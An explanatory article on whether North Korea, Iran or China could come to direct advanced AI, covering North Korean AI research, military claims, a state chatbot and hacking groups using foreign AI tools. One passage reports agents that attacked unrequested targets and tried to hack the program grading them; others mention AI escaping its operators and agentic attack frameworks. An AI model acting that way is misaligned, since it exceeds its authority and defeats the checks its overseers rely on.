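# The United States, North Korea, Iran and the AI race: whether hostile states could come to direct advanced AI, and whether restraint can hold

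## The argument that hostile states will build advanced AI if others stop

A common objection to slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that hostile governments would carry on while others held back, and would end up directing the most powerful systems in existence. People who raise this objection often name North Korea and Iran, whose nuclear programmes went ahead against the wishes of most other governments, or China, the only country close to the United States in AI. "Hostile" is a relative term here for a government that treats another as an enemy. To Iran and North Korea, the United States is a hostile state, and it fought a war with Iran in 2026.

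The objection goes back at least to 2023, when researchers first called publicly for a pause. It returned in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that Beijing spoke of "fearmongering".

### Where the states stand

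The United States and China have the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that China was "second only to the United States in AI capabilities". The size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Lee's *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI* cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. The research group Epoch AI measures the gap in time and finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. Both figures can be right, since a few points on a test may take months to gain.

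North Korea and Iran are far from competing in this race. Heavy sanctions limit the chips they can buy, and neither has trained a model that rivals the American or Chinese ones. Both still use AI. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) summarises two company reports of such use. Anthropic found foreign actors, some based in Iran, using its model Claude in hacking, influence, surveillance and fraud operations and to support weapons development. Google detected attempts by actors linked to North Korea and Iran, among others, to use its Gemini model for hacking, disinformation, espionage and crime. An actor "linked to" a country may not work for its government, and neither company's findings establish how much the models helped.

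### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so the standard rises as models improve. Developers train one by feeding a network enormous quantities of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The processing work this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In a policy paper on keeping the democracies' lead over China, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Running the finished model is called inference, and answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training.

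A poor or isolated government that obtains a model's weights can run the model (inference) on suitable hardware without paying to train it. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download. A state can also try to steal weights, buy access through a front, or train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

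The remaining concept, the security dilemma, comes from international relations. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm, cheating would gain them little, mutual restraint would benefit them greatly, mutual hostility would harm them badly, and each expects the other to cooperate. The dilemma also eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

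AI seems to do badly on the last of these conditions. A model that finds software flaws helps both the defenders who patch them and the attackers who exploit them. The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training a more powerful model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. A bid for supremacy may also provoke attack. A 2025 study by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, summarised in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), argued that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would invite sabotage by its rivals, including strikes on data centres.

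The security dilemma does not explain every state's pursuit of advanced AI, however. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses it to explain competition and war between states whose basic goals are compatible. A government that wants advanced AI because its enemy is building it might slow down if the enemy did, but American restraint would not remove the motive to use AI for stealing money or watching one's own population.

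### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the objection at length in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He supposes that billions of superintelligent AI scientists, much smarter than the smartest human scientists, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress became sufficiently fast.

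From this he concludes that a treaty would not hold, because any party could start a secret crash programme, and the fear that others were doing so would push everyone to cheat first. He grants that arms control worked in the 1980s, but attributes this to the thousands of warheads each superpower kept, which meant that cheating by building some more gave no decisive advantage. An agreement to hold back from superintelligence would lack that protection. His argument depends on the claim that a lead of a few months is decisive. If a country needs a lead of years to defeat a nuclear-armed rival, the other parties have time to notice a breach and respond.

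Aschenbrenner fears that "North Korea, Iran, and co." will steal model weights from badly guarded American laboratories; he does not describe them training superintelligence themselves. He thinks North Korea's biological weapons programme is limited by its small number of top scientists, and he imagines it with millions of superintelligences at its disposal. This scenario supports guarding weights more strongly than it supports hurrying to build advanced AI, because North Korea would be stealing a model that an American company had trained.

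The essay's 2024 assessment that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories no longer fits the measurements above. The essay also allowed for slowing down. It proposed that the United States build a lead of about two years, use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical point, and offer its rivals a deal once they could see that they had lost. This differs from what treaty advocates propose largely in the order of steps, because the United States would secure its lead before seeking an agreement.

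In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but in the same passage he asks for a slower pace. He runs a company that sells frontier models, so he stands to lose more from a pause than most people who argue about one. Still, his position shows that someone can accept this argument against a pause and reject it as an argument against slowing down.

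### Four premises

Taken apart, the objection consists of four claims:

1. Hostile states will continue to develop AI whatever others do.
2. Continuing will bring them powerful systems.
3. They could direct those systems to their own ends, which means setting the systems' goals and having the systems carry them out.
4. Restraint by the leading country makes this outcome more likely.

All four conditions have to hold for the same state. North Korea might well ignore an agreement, but it seems unlikely to be able to build a frontier model. China clearly has the ability, but its officials have called for international rules on AI, so whether it would defy an agreement is an open question. Citing North Korea for the will and China for the means does not show that any one country has both.

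The evidence on whether hostile states would keep developing AI if others stopped is mostly historical. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that there were five recognised nuclear powers when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, that four more countries have acquired the bomb since, and that the treaty did not deter North Korea. This record shows that a treaty alone will not stop a determined government, but not how many more countries would have built the bomb without one. Sandeep Kumar Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, told Mint (2026) that some countries could likewise continue outside an AI agreement.

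"Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues against this view using the example of North Korea. It says that North Korea's rulers broke international law to get nuclear weapons but have never used them on an enemy because they do not want to die. If they understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including them, it argues, they would want a ban as much as anybody. This argument depends heavily on what leaders believe. The page concedes that a government that saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of extinction might gamble. In that case, it proposes that the major powers do more than set an example, by threatening force and using it if the threat fails.

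Whether a state that kept developing AI would obtain powerful systems depends on its access to chips, electricity, money and engineers, and on how well others secure their laboratories. China already has models near the frontier. For North Korea and Iran, the answer depends on how what a training run requires compares with what they can buy, smuggle or steal.

Evidence on whether hostile states could direct the AI they obtained comes from accidents and from research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or operators intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an accident in the summer of 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. If one of the best-funded developers can lose control of its agents, there is little reason to expect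 a less experienced government to do better. TIME's *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* argued in 2023 that although one side can win an ordinary arms race, the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

The premise that a hostile state could direct the AI it builds is more plausible for modest systems than for very powerful ones. Hackers already get useful work out of today's models, but nobody has shown that anyone could keep a superintelligence following its instructions. A hostile state's programme could be dangerous even if the state lost control of it, because a system that escaped its operators in Pyongyang could do damage well beyond North Korea.

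Testing the claim that restraint makes things worse means comparing a future with a slowdown to one without, and only one of them will happen. Researchers use formal models of races and estimates of how much a follower's progress depends on the leader's. The effect of restraint also depends on who slows down. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with a supporter proposing a mutual, enforceable agreement with China and an opponent objecting that America cannot pause unilaterally. A unilateral halt lets a rival gain ground if the rival can advance alone, while an agreement that both sides can check gives it far less opportunity to do so.

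### Three different worries

People who raise the objection often have one of three situations in mind, and restraint affects each of them differently.

One is that a rival overtakes the leader at the frontier. What counts here is relative position, and China is the only candidate.

A weak state could also reach a dangerous level of capability later, without ever leading. A model that can help design a pathogen is still dangerous if an American company has a better one, although the better one may help with defence. An American lead therefore does not prevent this outcome. Slower progress at the frontier might delay it if the weak state depends on copying, and the delay would be useful to the extent that others use it to develop vaccines, fix software and improve security.

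Last, a weak state today uses someone else's model, and slowing the training of new models does almost nothing about this. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reassures ordinary users that if companies stopped building anything stronger tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as before. Hackers could keep using them too. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight program against Taiwanese government websites, and concludes that advocates of a pause are too late. That is true for models already in circulation, but a pause could still prevent stronger ones from being trained.

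### The case that slowing down need not lose the lead

The most detailed recent reply, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026), addresses the danger of being overtaken by asking how much of China's progress depends on America's. It calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind others. Chinese companies distil American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proven, and buy older training data at a fraction of its original price.

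The estimate builds on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times the AI compute of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories did not draw on American work.

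If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the balance might hardly change. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, Business Standard reports. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the American lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it. Each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the step before, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than one might expect.

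The figure of six and a half months is the weak point in the calculation, because IFP had to calibrate it on scarce evidence, such as the distillation experiments of the Chinese company DeepSeek. China may also become less able to learn from American models. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such measures held, China would fall further behind at first. But its speed would depend less on America's, so a long American slowdown would then directly reduce the American lead.

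## North Korea's own AI research and weapons

North Korea has worked on AI since the 1990s and continued under sanctions, which fits the claim that a determined state will carry on whatever others do. Its progress is harder to establish because its researchers publish little abroad, most reports of its AI weapons come from its own state media, and foreign analysts know its one public chatbot only from television footage.

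### From Eunbyul to a university AI institute

An early product of North Korea's AI research was Eunbyul, a 1998 program for playing the board game Go. Hyuk Kim surveyed the country's AI work for 38 North, an American research project that monitors North Korea, and found that much of it dealt with practical problems at home (*North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2024). Scientists applied AI to forecasting air pollution and drought, to the vibration of hydroelectric turbines and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to checking whether people wore their masks properly. More recently they have moved into facial recognition, tracking several objects at once and voice synthesis, according to an analysis by Kim Min-jung of South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, reported by Newsspace.

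The government founded an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and placed it under the bureau that ran the information industry. That bureau became a ministry in 2021, after rivalry between agencies had held back the effort for years. Kim Il Sung University, the country's leading university, opened a centre for work such as voice and text recognition in 2014, and many other universities introduced AI courses from 2018. In April 2019 the state amended its constitution to make "informatization" one of the aims of the economy.

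In July 2025 Kim Il Sung University renamed its Faculty of Information Science the AI Technology Research Institute, according to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*. The name seems to be a little older, though. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US* reports that a North Korean propaganda outlet used it in February 2025, when it showed the institute's staff studying a document headed "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing". It is unclear whether the staff could use ChatGPT itself, because North Korea heavily restricts internet access (The Korea Times, 2025).

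The institute's director, Kim Kwang-hyok, described its work that July in an interview with Choson Sinbo, a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan. According to KBS World's summary, *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia trong lĩnh vực trí tuệ*, he said the institute was working on generative AI in Korean and its translation program Ryongma had been on North Korean smartphones since 2021. He also said the country was sending students and researchers to Russia and elsewhere, and admitted that sanctions made cooperation difficult.

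### What the published research shows

Hyuk Kim worked from open sources, mainly journal articles, state media and advertisements. The example with the clearest military purpose is a 2022 paper in the North Korean journal *Information Science* on a battle simulation. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. The program earned rewards for winning the battle, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for the share of the fight it survived.

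The paper does not explain what the program controlled or describe the battlefield, so Hyuk Kim inferred what he could from the rewards. They counted shells, which suggested to him a tactical fight involving artillery. He also noticed that the paper cited a Chinese study of simulated air combat whose lead author belongs to a military research institution. He concluded that North Korea might plausibly want such simulations for military planning. The rewards are good evidence of what the program was learning to do, but the citation is weaker evidence because researchers cite whatever helps them, and Hyuk Kim describes the existing simulations as embryonic.

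Hyuk Kim's civilian example comes from nuclear engineering. Two scientists at Kim Il Sung University and their colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by mixing and mutating them, to find the best fuel arrangement for a pressurised water reactor. A good arrangement keeps individual fuel rods from overheating and raises the power output. The scientists modelled a 1,000-megawatt reactor, much larger than any North Korea has run. Hyuk Kim treats the work as civilian but recommends watching these scientists, because they also study how fuel changes as it burns, and burned fuel contains plutonium.

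The evidence on surveillance is thinner, consisting of a flyer in which the Yalu River Technology Development Company advertises security cameras that use deep neural networks. The flyer does not show how many cameras the company has installed or how well they recognise people.

Hyuk Kim tried to measure North Korea's AI research as a whole in a follow-up study for 38 North, *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). He searched a database of peer-reviewed literature for about 800 technical terms and found 161 publications with North Korean authors between 2017 and 2023. That put the country 145th out of 160, about level with Togo, while China had roughly 860,000 publications. Chinese researchers were by far the most frequent partners, contributing to about 70 of the North Korean publications, although a United Nations resolution of November 2016 prohibits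 scientific cooperation with the country.

The count of 161 papers probably understates the research by an unknown amount. The database leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, including *Information Science*, so it would have missed the battle simulation, the most military paper Hyuk Kim had found. But some of his search terms are ordinary statistical methods, so a few of the papers counted may have little to do with AI. He also warns that the number of papers is a poor guide to technical ability. Still, even a large error would leave North Korea very far behind, and a state that hides its best work still needs trained people, which a small academic field produces slowly.

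### AI in drones, missiles and military plans

North Korea's military claims are bolder. In March 2025 state media showed Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, watching tests of suicide drones that supposedly used AI. He told KCNA, the state news agency, that unmanned aircraft and AI should be a top priority in modernising the armed forces (Nover, 2025, *North Korea preps new kamikaze drones*). At another drone test that September he called for the rapid development of newly introduced AI technology. Weeks later, at an arms exhibition, he promised to make AI and unmanned systems central to military modernisation, according to The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes*.

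The ruling party then took up the policy. Its Ninth Congress opened on 19 February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, February 25, 2026* (2026). The congress committed every service to use AI in modernising its forces and battle plans, according to *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026), an essay by Boston College political scientist Khang Vu that QOSHE reposted from The Diplomat. The services include the Strategic Force, which operates the nuclear missiles.

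North Korea made its most specific claim so far in May 2026, when KCNA announced tests of several weapons under Kim Jong Un's supervision, including the "AI-guided hit accuracy" of a tactical cruise missile. The Independent's *North Korea ‘admits using artificial intelligence’ in new missile test* (2026) adds that analysts considered this the first time North Korea had publicly acknowledged AI in a missile. The tests also covered the warhead of a ballistic missile and the navigation of a 240-millimetre rocket, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Kim Jong Un unveils North Korea's new AI-guided missile system* (2026).

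State media is the only evidence that the drones and the missile use AI. Foreign radar can confirm that a missile flew, but not what software steered it. Cruise missiles navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps long before modern machine learning, so "AI-guided" could mean a trained image-recognition system or an older method under a new name. The leader's orders and the party's commitment are also known through state media, but this is less of a problem because a public order from Kim Jong Un is a fact about policy, whatever the engineers later achieve.

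The claim about Research Center 227 does not come from Pyongyang. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes the centre as a new AI unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence agency. It is one of several units that North Korea is reportedly setting up near the universities that train its hackers, apparently to bring home skills its IT workers learn at foreign companies. The article introduces all this with "reporting suggests" but does not identify the reporting, so the centre's existence is plausible but its work is unconfirmed.

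A country with few chips can readily build the weapons. Software that recognises a vehicle from a drone's camera can run on a small processor, and has existed for years. Vu expects shortages of chips and electricity to hold back large-scale training, and he also doubts the quality of the data. He expects North Korea to train its systems on whatever battlefield data Russia is willing to share from its war against Ukraine. Most of that war has been fought on land, with trenches and a great deal of space behind the front. Seoul, by contrast, lies 50 kilometres from the border, and wargames for Korea tend to assume total war from the start. North Korea's navy, air force and nuclear forces would have to rely on simulations instead.

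None of this requires a frontier model. North Korea could keep improving its drones just as well under almost any agreement limiting the training of large models as it could if American companies trained at full speed. These weapons are therefore a reason for South Korea to strengthen its air defences, but they have little bearing on whether the leading developers should slow down.

### Fountain of Wisdom

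Generative AI is closer to what people mean by an AI race. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute and Phurunhanul Trading Co, a Pyongyang company that also sells smartphones, exhibited a chatbot called "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" at the National Exhibition of IT Successes from 19 to 30 October 2026. An educational television channel showed it on 17 November, and Martyn Williams examined the footage for 38 North that month. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026) carries the Reuters account of his analysis.

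The screen looks much like ChatGPT's, with past conversations on the left and the current one on the right. The system takes questions in Korean or English and can translate. The visible history included questions about the compatibility of the game-making program Unity and about what to take for a headache, according to Ynet's *צפון קוריאה חשפה צ'אטבוט AI עם אזהרה*.

Williams also spotted a classifier that sorts each question before it reaches the language model. In the demonstration, it labelled one query a "factual knowledge question". It could presumably block other queries, though the quoted parts of his analysis describe no refusal. A notice at the bottom of the screen limits users to science and technology, forbids "socio-political" and "uncultured" questions, and holds users solely responsible for misuse. Williams took the ban as a hint that the underlying model can discuss more than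 its owners allow, since there would be little point in forbidding questions it could not answer.

Kim Min-jung told Radio Free Asia for *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) that the government wants to use the chatbot to direct citizens' curiosity into an outlet it controls before they turn to foreign media. NK Insider's *North Korea isn't building the next ChatGPT. It's building something else* similarly argues that AI serves a political purpose, based on state newspapers, which present it as a tool for national strength and state authority.

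A banner beside the exhibit advertised a generative model of "our style", a phrase that in North Korea usually means home-made. Williams thinks the developers more likely started from an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The main argument for this is cost. Training a large language model from scratch typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and North Korea has no known large data centres. Adapting a published model is far cheaper. Kim Min-jung says that further training on a country's own language and data needs only a few older chips, and the resulting model can run without an internet connection.

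In a June 2026 paper, researchers at North Korea's State Academy of Sciences described building a smaller version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it on Korean text and used it in a handwriting recognition system. The paper is only indirect evidence about the chatbot. The researchers reused OpenAI's public design, but Kim Min-jung cautions that this does not show that they downloaded OpenAI's weights or that the chatbot has a foreign base. The paper also lends a little support to the banner, because it suggests that North Korean researchers can train a small model of their own, although a model of that size would make a poor chatbot.

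The idea that the chatbot is built on a foreign model is an inference from what North Korea can afford, and nobody has found a trace of Gemma or Qwen in it. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* lists other possibilities, including a system that looks up answers in approved documents and an existing model with special instructions. The developers have not disclosed the hardware or the training data, and no outsider has measured the accuracy of its answers. It is unclear how many North Koreans can use it. Someone with access could probably narrow down the base model by comparing the chatbot's answers and mistakes with those of published models.

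If Williams is right, the chatbot is evidence that North Korea can adapt a model but gives little evidence of whether it could train one. The chatbot's quality would then depend on what American and Chinese companies choose to publish.

### AI in the command of nuclear weapons

The most dangerous use of AI in North Korea might involve quite a weak system. Vu argues that using AI in nuclear command could lead to an unintended nuclear war.

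North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons first, even against a conventional attack, and according to Vu it has given field commanders some advance authority to launch them. It also fears a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leadership before it can give orders. Vu thinks American operations in Venezuela and Iran make such a strike highly likely in a Korean war. A system that identified targets and retaliated by itself once it lost contact with the leadership would address that fear, because killing Kim Jong Un would no longer prevent retaliation.

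The same system might mistake a broken communications link for a decapitation strike, or a harmless object in the air for an incoming missile. Because its developers would have trained it on simulations, it could malfunction when real data differed even slightly from them. Nuclear-armed submarines, which North Korea wants to add, would multiply the situations the system had to handle. The United States and South Korea would feel pressure to destroy North Korea's missiles early in a crisis, which would leave less time to defuse it.

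A North Korean law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command and control of the country's nuclear forces. The law doesn't mention AI, and "automatically" may mean only that officers must carry out a plan prepared in advance. The law otherwise reserves decisions on nuclear weapons to Kim Jong Un, so the automatic strike looks more like an exception for emergencies than a general transfer of power to commanders.

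The law also shows that much of the danger Vu describes does not depend on AI. A simple timer that triggers a launch when headquarters stops sending a signal would also do so if the link broke, and a frightened officer with standing orders might make the same mistake. AI adds the ability to interpret sensor data and pick targets without a person, which removes the last chance for someone to doubt the alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, but a machine trained to rely on the satellites might have classified it as real.

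Vu's argument about attacks on data centres is less convincing. Vu expects North Korea's enemies to attack its few data centres to disable the AI-enabled missiles, and fears that even small attacks could set off a nuclear war. But a trained model can be small enough to run on a computer at the launch site, so the missiles might not need the data centres after training. The scenario is more plausible for an early-warning system that combines data from the whole country in one place.

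No public evidence shows that North Korea has given AI any role in launching nuclear weapons. Vu's argument is conditional throughout, and 38 North mentions AI in the command of strategic forces only as something to expect in future. The Party Congress commitment covers the Strategic Force, but AI could serve that force in maintenance, planning or early warning without having any role in launch decisions. Vu thinks AI could make the arsenal more secure if it helped with early warning and targeting while people still made the launch decisions. Kim Jong Un also has a reason to be cautious, since he would not fully control a machine that could launch without him.

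Slowing frontier AI development would do little about this danger, because a crude classifier attached to a launch system is enough to create it. An American lead in AI might make the danger worse by making a decapitation strike on North Korea's leadership easier, which would be a severe form of the security dilemma. Vu wants any arms control agreement North Korea signs with Washington and Seoul to specify how it will keep AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own authority. Inspectors would find this hard to check, because they can count missiles from outside but would need access to the command system to see what its software is allowed to do.

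## North Korean hacking groups and foreign AI tools

North Korea seems to get more practical use from foreign AI than from anything its own institutes have built, and most of that use is in hacking. Its hackers steal cryptocurrency, spy on governments and companies, and take remote jobs under false names. They did all of this before chatbots existed, but they now use foreign AI tools for parts of the work. Their record is therefore good evidence on whether a state without a frontier model can direct models built by others.

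### Microsoft's assessment of eight groups

The broadest evidence comes from *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026), which Microsoft's threat intelligence team published on 29 October. The team rated eight North Korean groups' use of AI on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. Three groups, Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet, had reached the operationalized stage, where groups use AI throughout their workflow, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). Four were accelerating and one was expanding. "Sleet" is Microsoft's label for groups it ties to North Korea. Other companies have their own names for the same hackers, and these names may not match actual units in North Korea.

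Much of the evidence that North Korean hacking groups use AI concerns how fast they work. Between 8 and 12 June 2026, Jade Sleet posed as recruiters for three different fake companies. In August and September, Onyx Sleet produced more than 100 decoy documents aimed at South Korean users, and the files' metadata showed that it made dozens at a time within minutes. Microsoft thinks an AI platform very likely wrote them. An ordinary script that fills names into a template can also produce dozens of files in minutes, so the timing alone would not prove that Onyx Sleet used AI. Infobae reports that Microsoft also thinks Sapphire Sleet probably used AI in an August attack on developers who use the programming language Rust.

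The scale measures how much a group uses AI, not how much more it steals as a result. For example, Microsoft detected what may be synthetic voice and video from Emerald Sleet but could not measure what difference they made, according to OKDiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte*. Microsoft also sells security products, so it has some incentive to describe the threat as serious.

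However, the company concluded that people still direct the operations and that their aims are still to raise money, gather intelligence and sometimes do damage. In most of these cases a person chooses the target and hands parts of the job to an AI tool, which is a modest form of directing AI.

### Agents that plan and carry out an attack

Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet have gone further, using ARTEX since late October 2026. ARTEX is an open-source program for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). This is very close to directing an AI system, and neither group had to build that system.

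ARTEX appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July, about three months before Microsoft saw the North Korean groups using it. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft takes this as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they come out. If so, delaying the release of a dangerous tool would also delay North Korea's access to it.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, described hackers' use of AI agents as early experimentation that the company had not yet observed at scale and that was limited by reliability and operational risk. By November, Microsoft had reported several separate campaigns using ARTEX. In one, the China-aligned group Storm-0940 went from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. Help Net Security reports no comparable result for the two North Korean groups, so there is better evidence that they used ARTEX than that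 they succeeded with it.

Microsoft says that ARTEX uses no new attack techniques and by default does nothing to conceal its activity. Its bursts of machine-speed requests stand out in network logs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reached the same conclusion about such programs in general, but warns that later ones may be harder to detect. Being easy to detect is a serious drawback for spies who want to stay in a network for months, but it matters less to thieves who can finish within an hour.

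### What AI does for less skilled hackers

AI may help less skilled hackers the most. In April 2026 the security company Expel described a group it calls HexagonalRodent, which targets individual programmers on cryptocurrency projects. The hackers offer a job and ask the applicant to complete a skills test that contains malware. Infobae reports that, according to Expel, the group's malware collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 computers in the first three months of 2026. The wallets held up to $12 million in total, or about $450 each on average. Expel could not confirm how much the hackers withdrew, because some owners may have protected their wallets with a physical key.

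The group left its prompts exposed, which provides unusually direct evidence that it used AI. Its members used commercial American AI tools to build fake company websites, write malware and solve everyday technical problems, according to Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026). Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, told Wired that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but few are highly skilled. He thinks AI lets the others run successful campaigns.

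OpenAI described less serious misuse than Hutchins did. It acknowledged that a small number of accounts had asked about topics with both legitimate and harmful uses, but called this limited use rather than sustained malware development. It also said its safety systems had redirected openly malicious requests. Hutchins and OpenAI could both be right, since the group spread its work over several companies' products and OpenAI could see only the activity on its own.

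### Remote IT workers

Jasper Sleet, one of the three groups at Microsoft's top stage, makes much of its money from wages. Its members apply for remote software jobs in the West under false identities. "Facilitators" in the employer's country help them apply, and often keep the laptops that employers send out and help the workers connect to them from abroad. The workers send their pay home, and some have threatened to leak company data after losing their jobs, according to Mediafax's *Microsoft susține că agenți nord-coreeni folosesc inteligența artificială*.

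One American facilitator, Christina Chapman, helped North Koreans get work at 309 US companies using identities stolen from 68 people. The fraud brought in more than $17 million, and she was sentenced to 102 months in prison, according to US Justice Department figures cited by HeadTopics.

AI helps with nearly every stage of this fraud. It drafts applications, disguises faces and voices, supplies answers in interviews and keeps the details of several invented identities consistent. Greg Schlomer, a Microsoft analyst, said on the company's threat intelligence podcast in March 2026 that the operation had thousands of members in loosely organised cells, which left them free to try new tools early. He thought more bureaucratic groups such as Jade Sleet probably lacked that freedom. By October Microsoft had placed Jade Sleet at the top stage too, so either the group had changed quickly or Microsoft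 had missed some of its earlier activity.

A few of these workers look for jobs in AI. 38 North describes one who got an interview at an AI-focused organisation through a recruiter in Florida and used a language model to answer the technical questions. The interview seemed to go well, and about 20 other companies with jobs in AI development showed interest in the worker the same day. Some North Korean IT workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property, and 38 North argues that jobs like these offer training and access to technology as well as pay.

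The evidence for this case is one investigator's unpublished notes from March 2025. They do not show that the organisation hired the worker or that anyone stole a model, and the worker may have applied simply because AI jobs pay well. But the case shows how North Korea could use a foreign model to get workers into the companies that build such models. An employer watching only for outside hackers could easily miss this.

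### The Bybit and Binance thefts

Cryptocurrency theft brings in far more than wages do. North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in 2025, according to an estimate by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, cited by Infobae, and $1.5 billion of it came from a single attack on the exchange Bybit. In October 2026 hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, another exchange, in 20 minutes. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* puts the theft at nearly 20 percent of North Korea's estimated annual economic output. Freezes of roughly $2.8 billion reduced the net loss to about $3.6 billion. The FBI blames a unit known as TraderTraitor, which Microsoft calls Jade Sleet and which may have only a dozen or so members.

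Nick Carlsen of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told The Straits Times that novel techniques suggest TraderTraitor is making ample use of AI in its recent hacks. He was speaking about those hacks in general, and the article does not describe the techniques. Binance has said its initial investigation found that an engineer's compromised laptop was a point of breach, which could explain how the hackers got in but not whether they used AI. The article cites no prompt, log or file from the theft that indicates AI use. Expel had that kind of evidence for HexagonalRodent.

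Microsoft's findings make Carlsen's claim more plausible. If Jade Sleet was using AI to approach possible victims in June, it might well have done the same while preparing the Binance theft. Carlsen says the group's "bread and butter is the human part", the patient work of winning over employees with access to important systems, and language models are good at helping with that. Still, the same group took $1.5 billion from Bybit in early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker. For now, it is a reasonable guess that AI played a part in the Binance theft.

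Victims' reports of AI use can be hard to confirm. In a separate case, an employee of a financial technology company reported seeing an apparent deepfake of another company's chief executive on a video call. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, investigated but could not recover forensic evidence to verify that the attackers had used AI, according to CoinGeek's *Google: North Korean hackers use AI-deepfakes to target crypto*.

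Yearly totals are also weak evidence of whether AI has made the hackers better, because a single attack can change them so much. Chainalysis counted $1.34 billion in North Korean thefts in 2024. The 2025 total was a record, but without the Bybit theft it would have been only about $0.5 billion. The groups also differ enormously in how much they take. HexagonalRodent, where the evidence for AI use is strongest, reached at most $12 million in three months, while TraderTraitor took about 500 times as much from Binance in 20 minutes.

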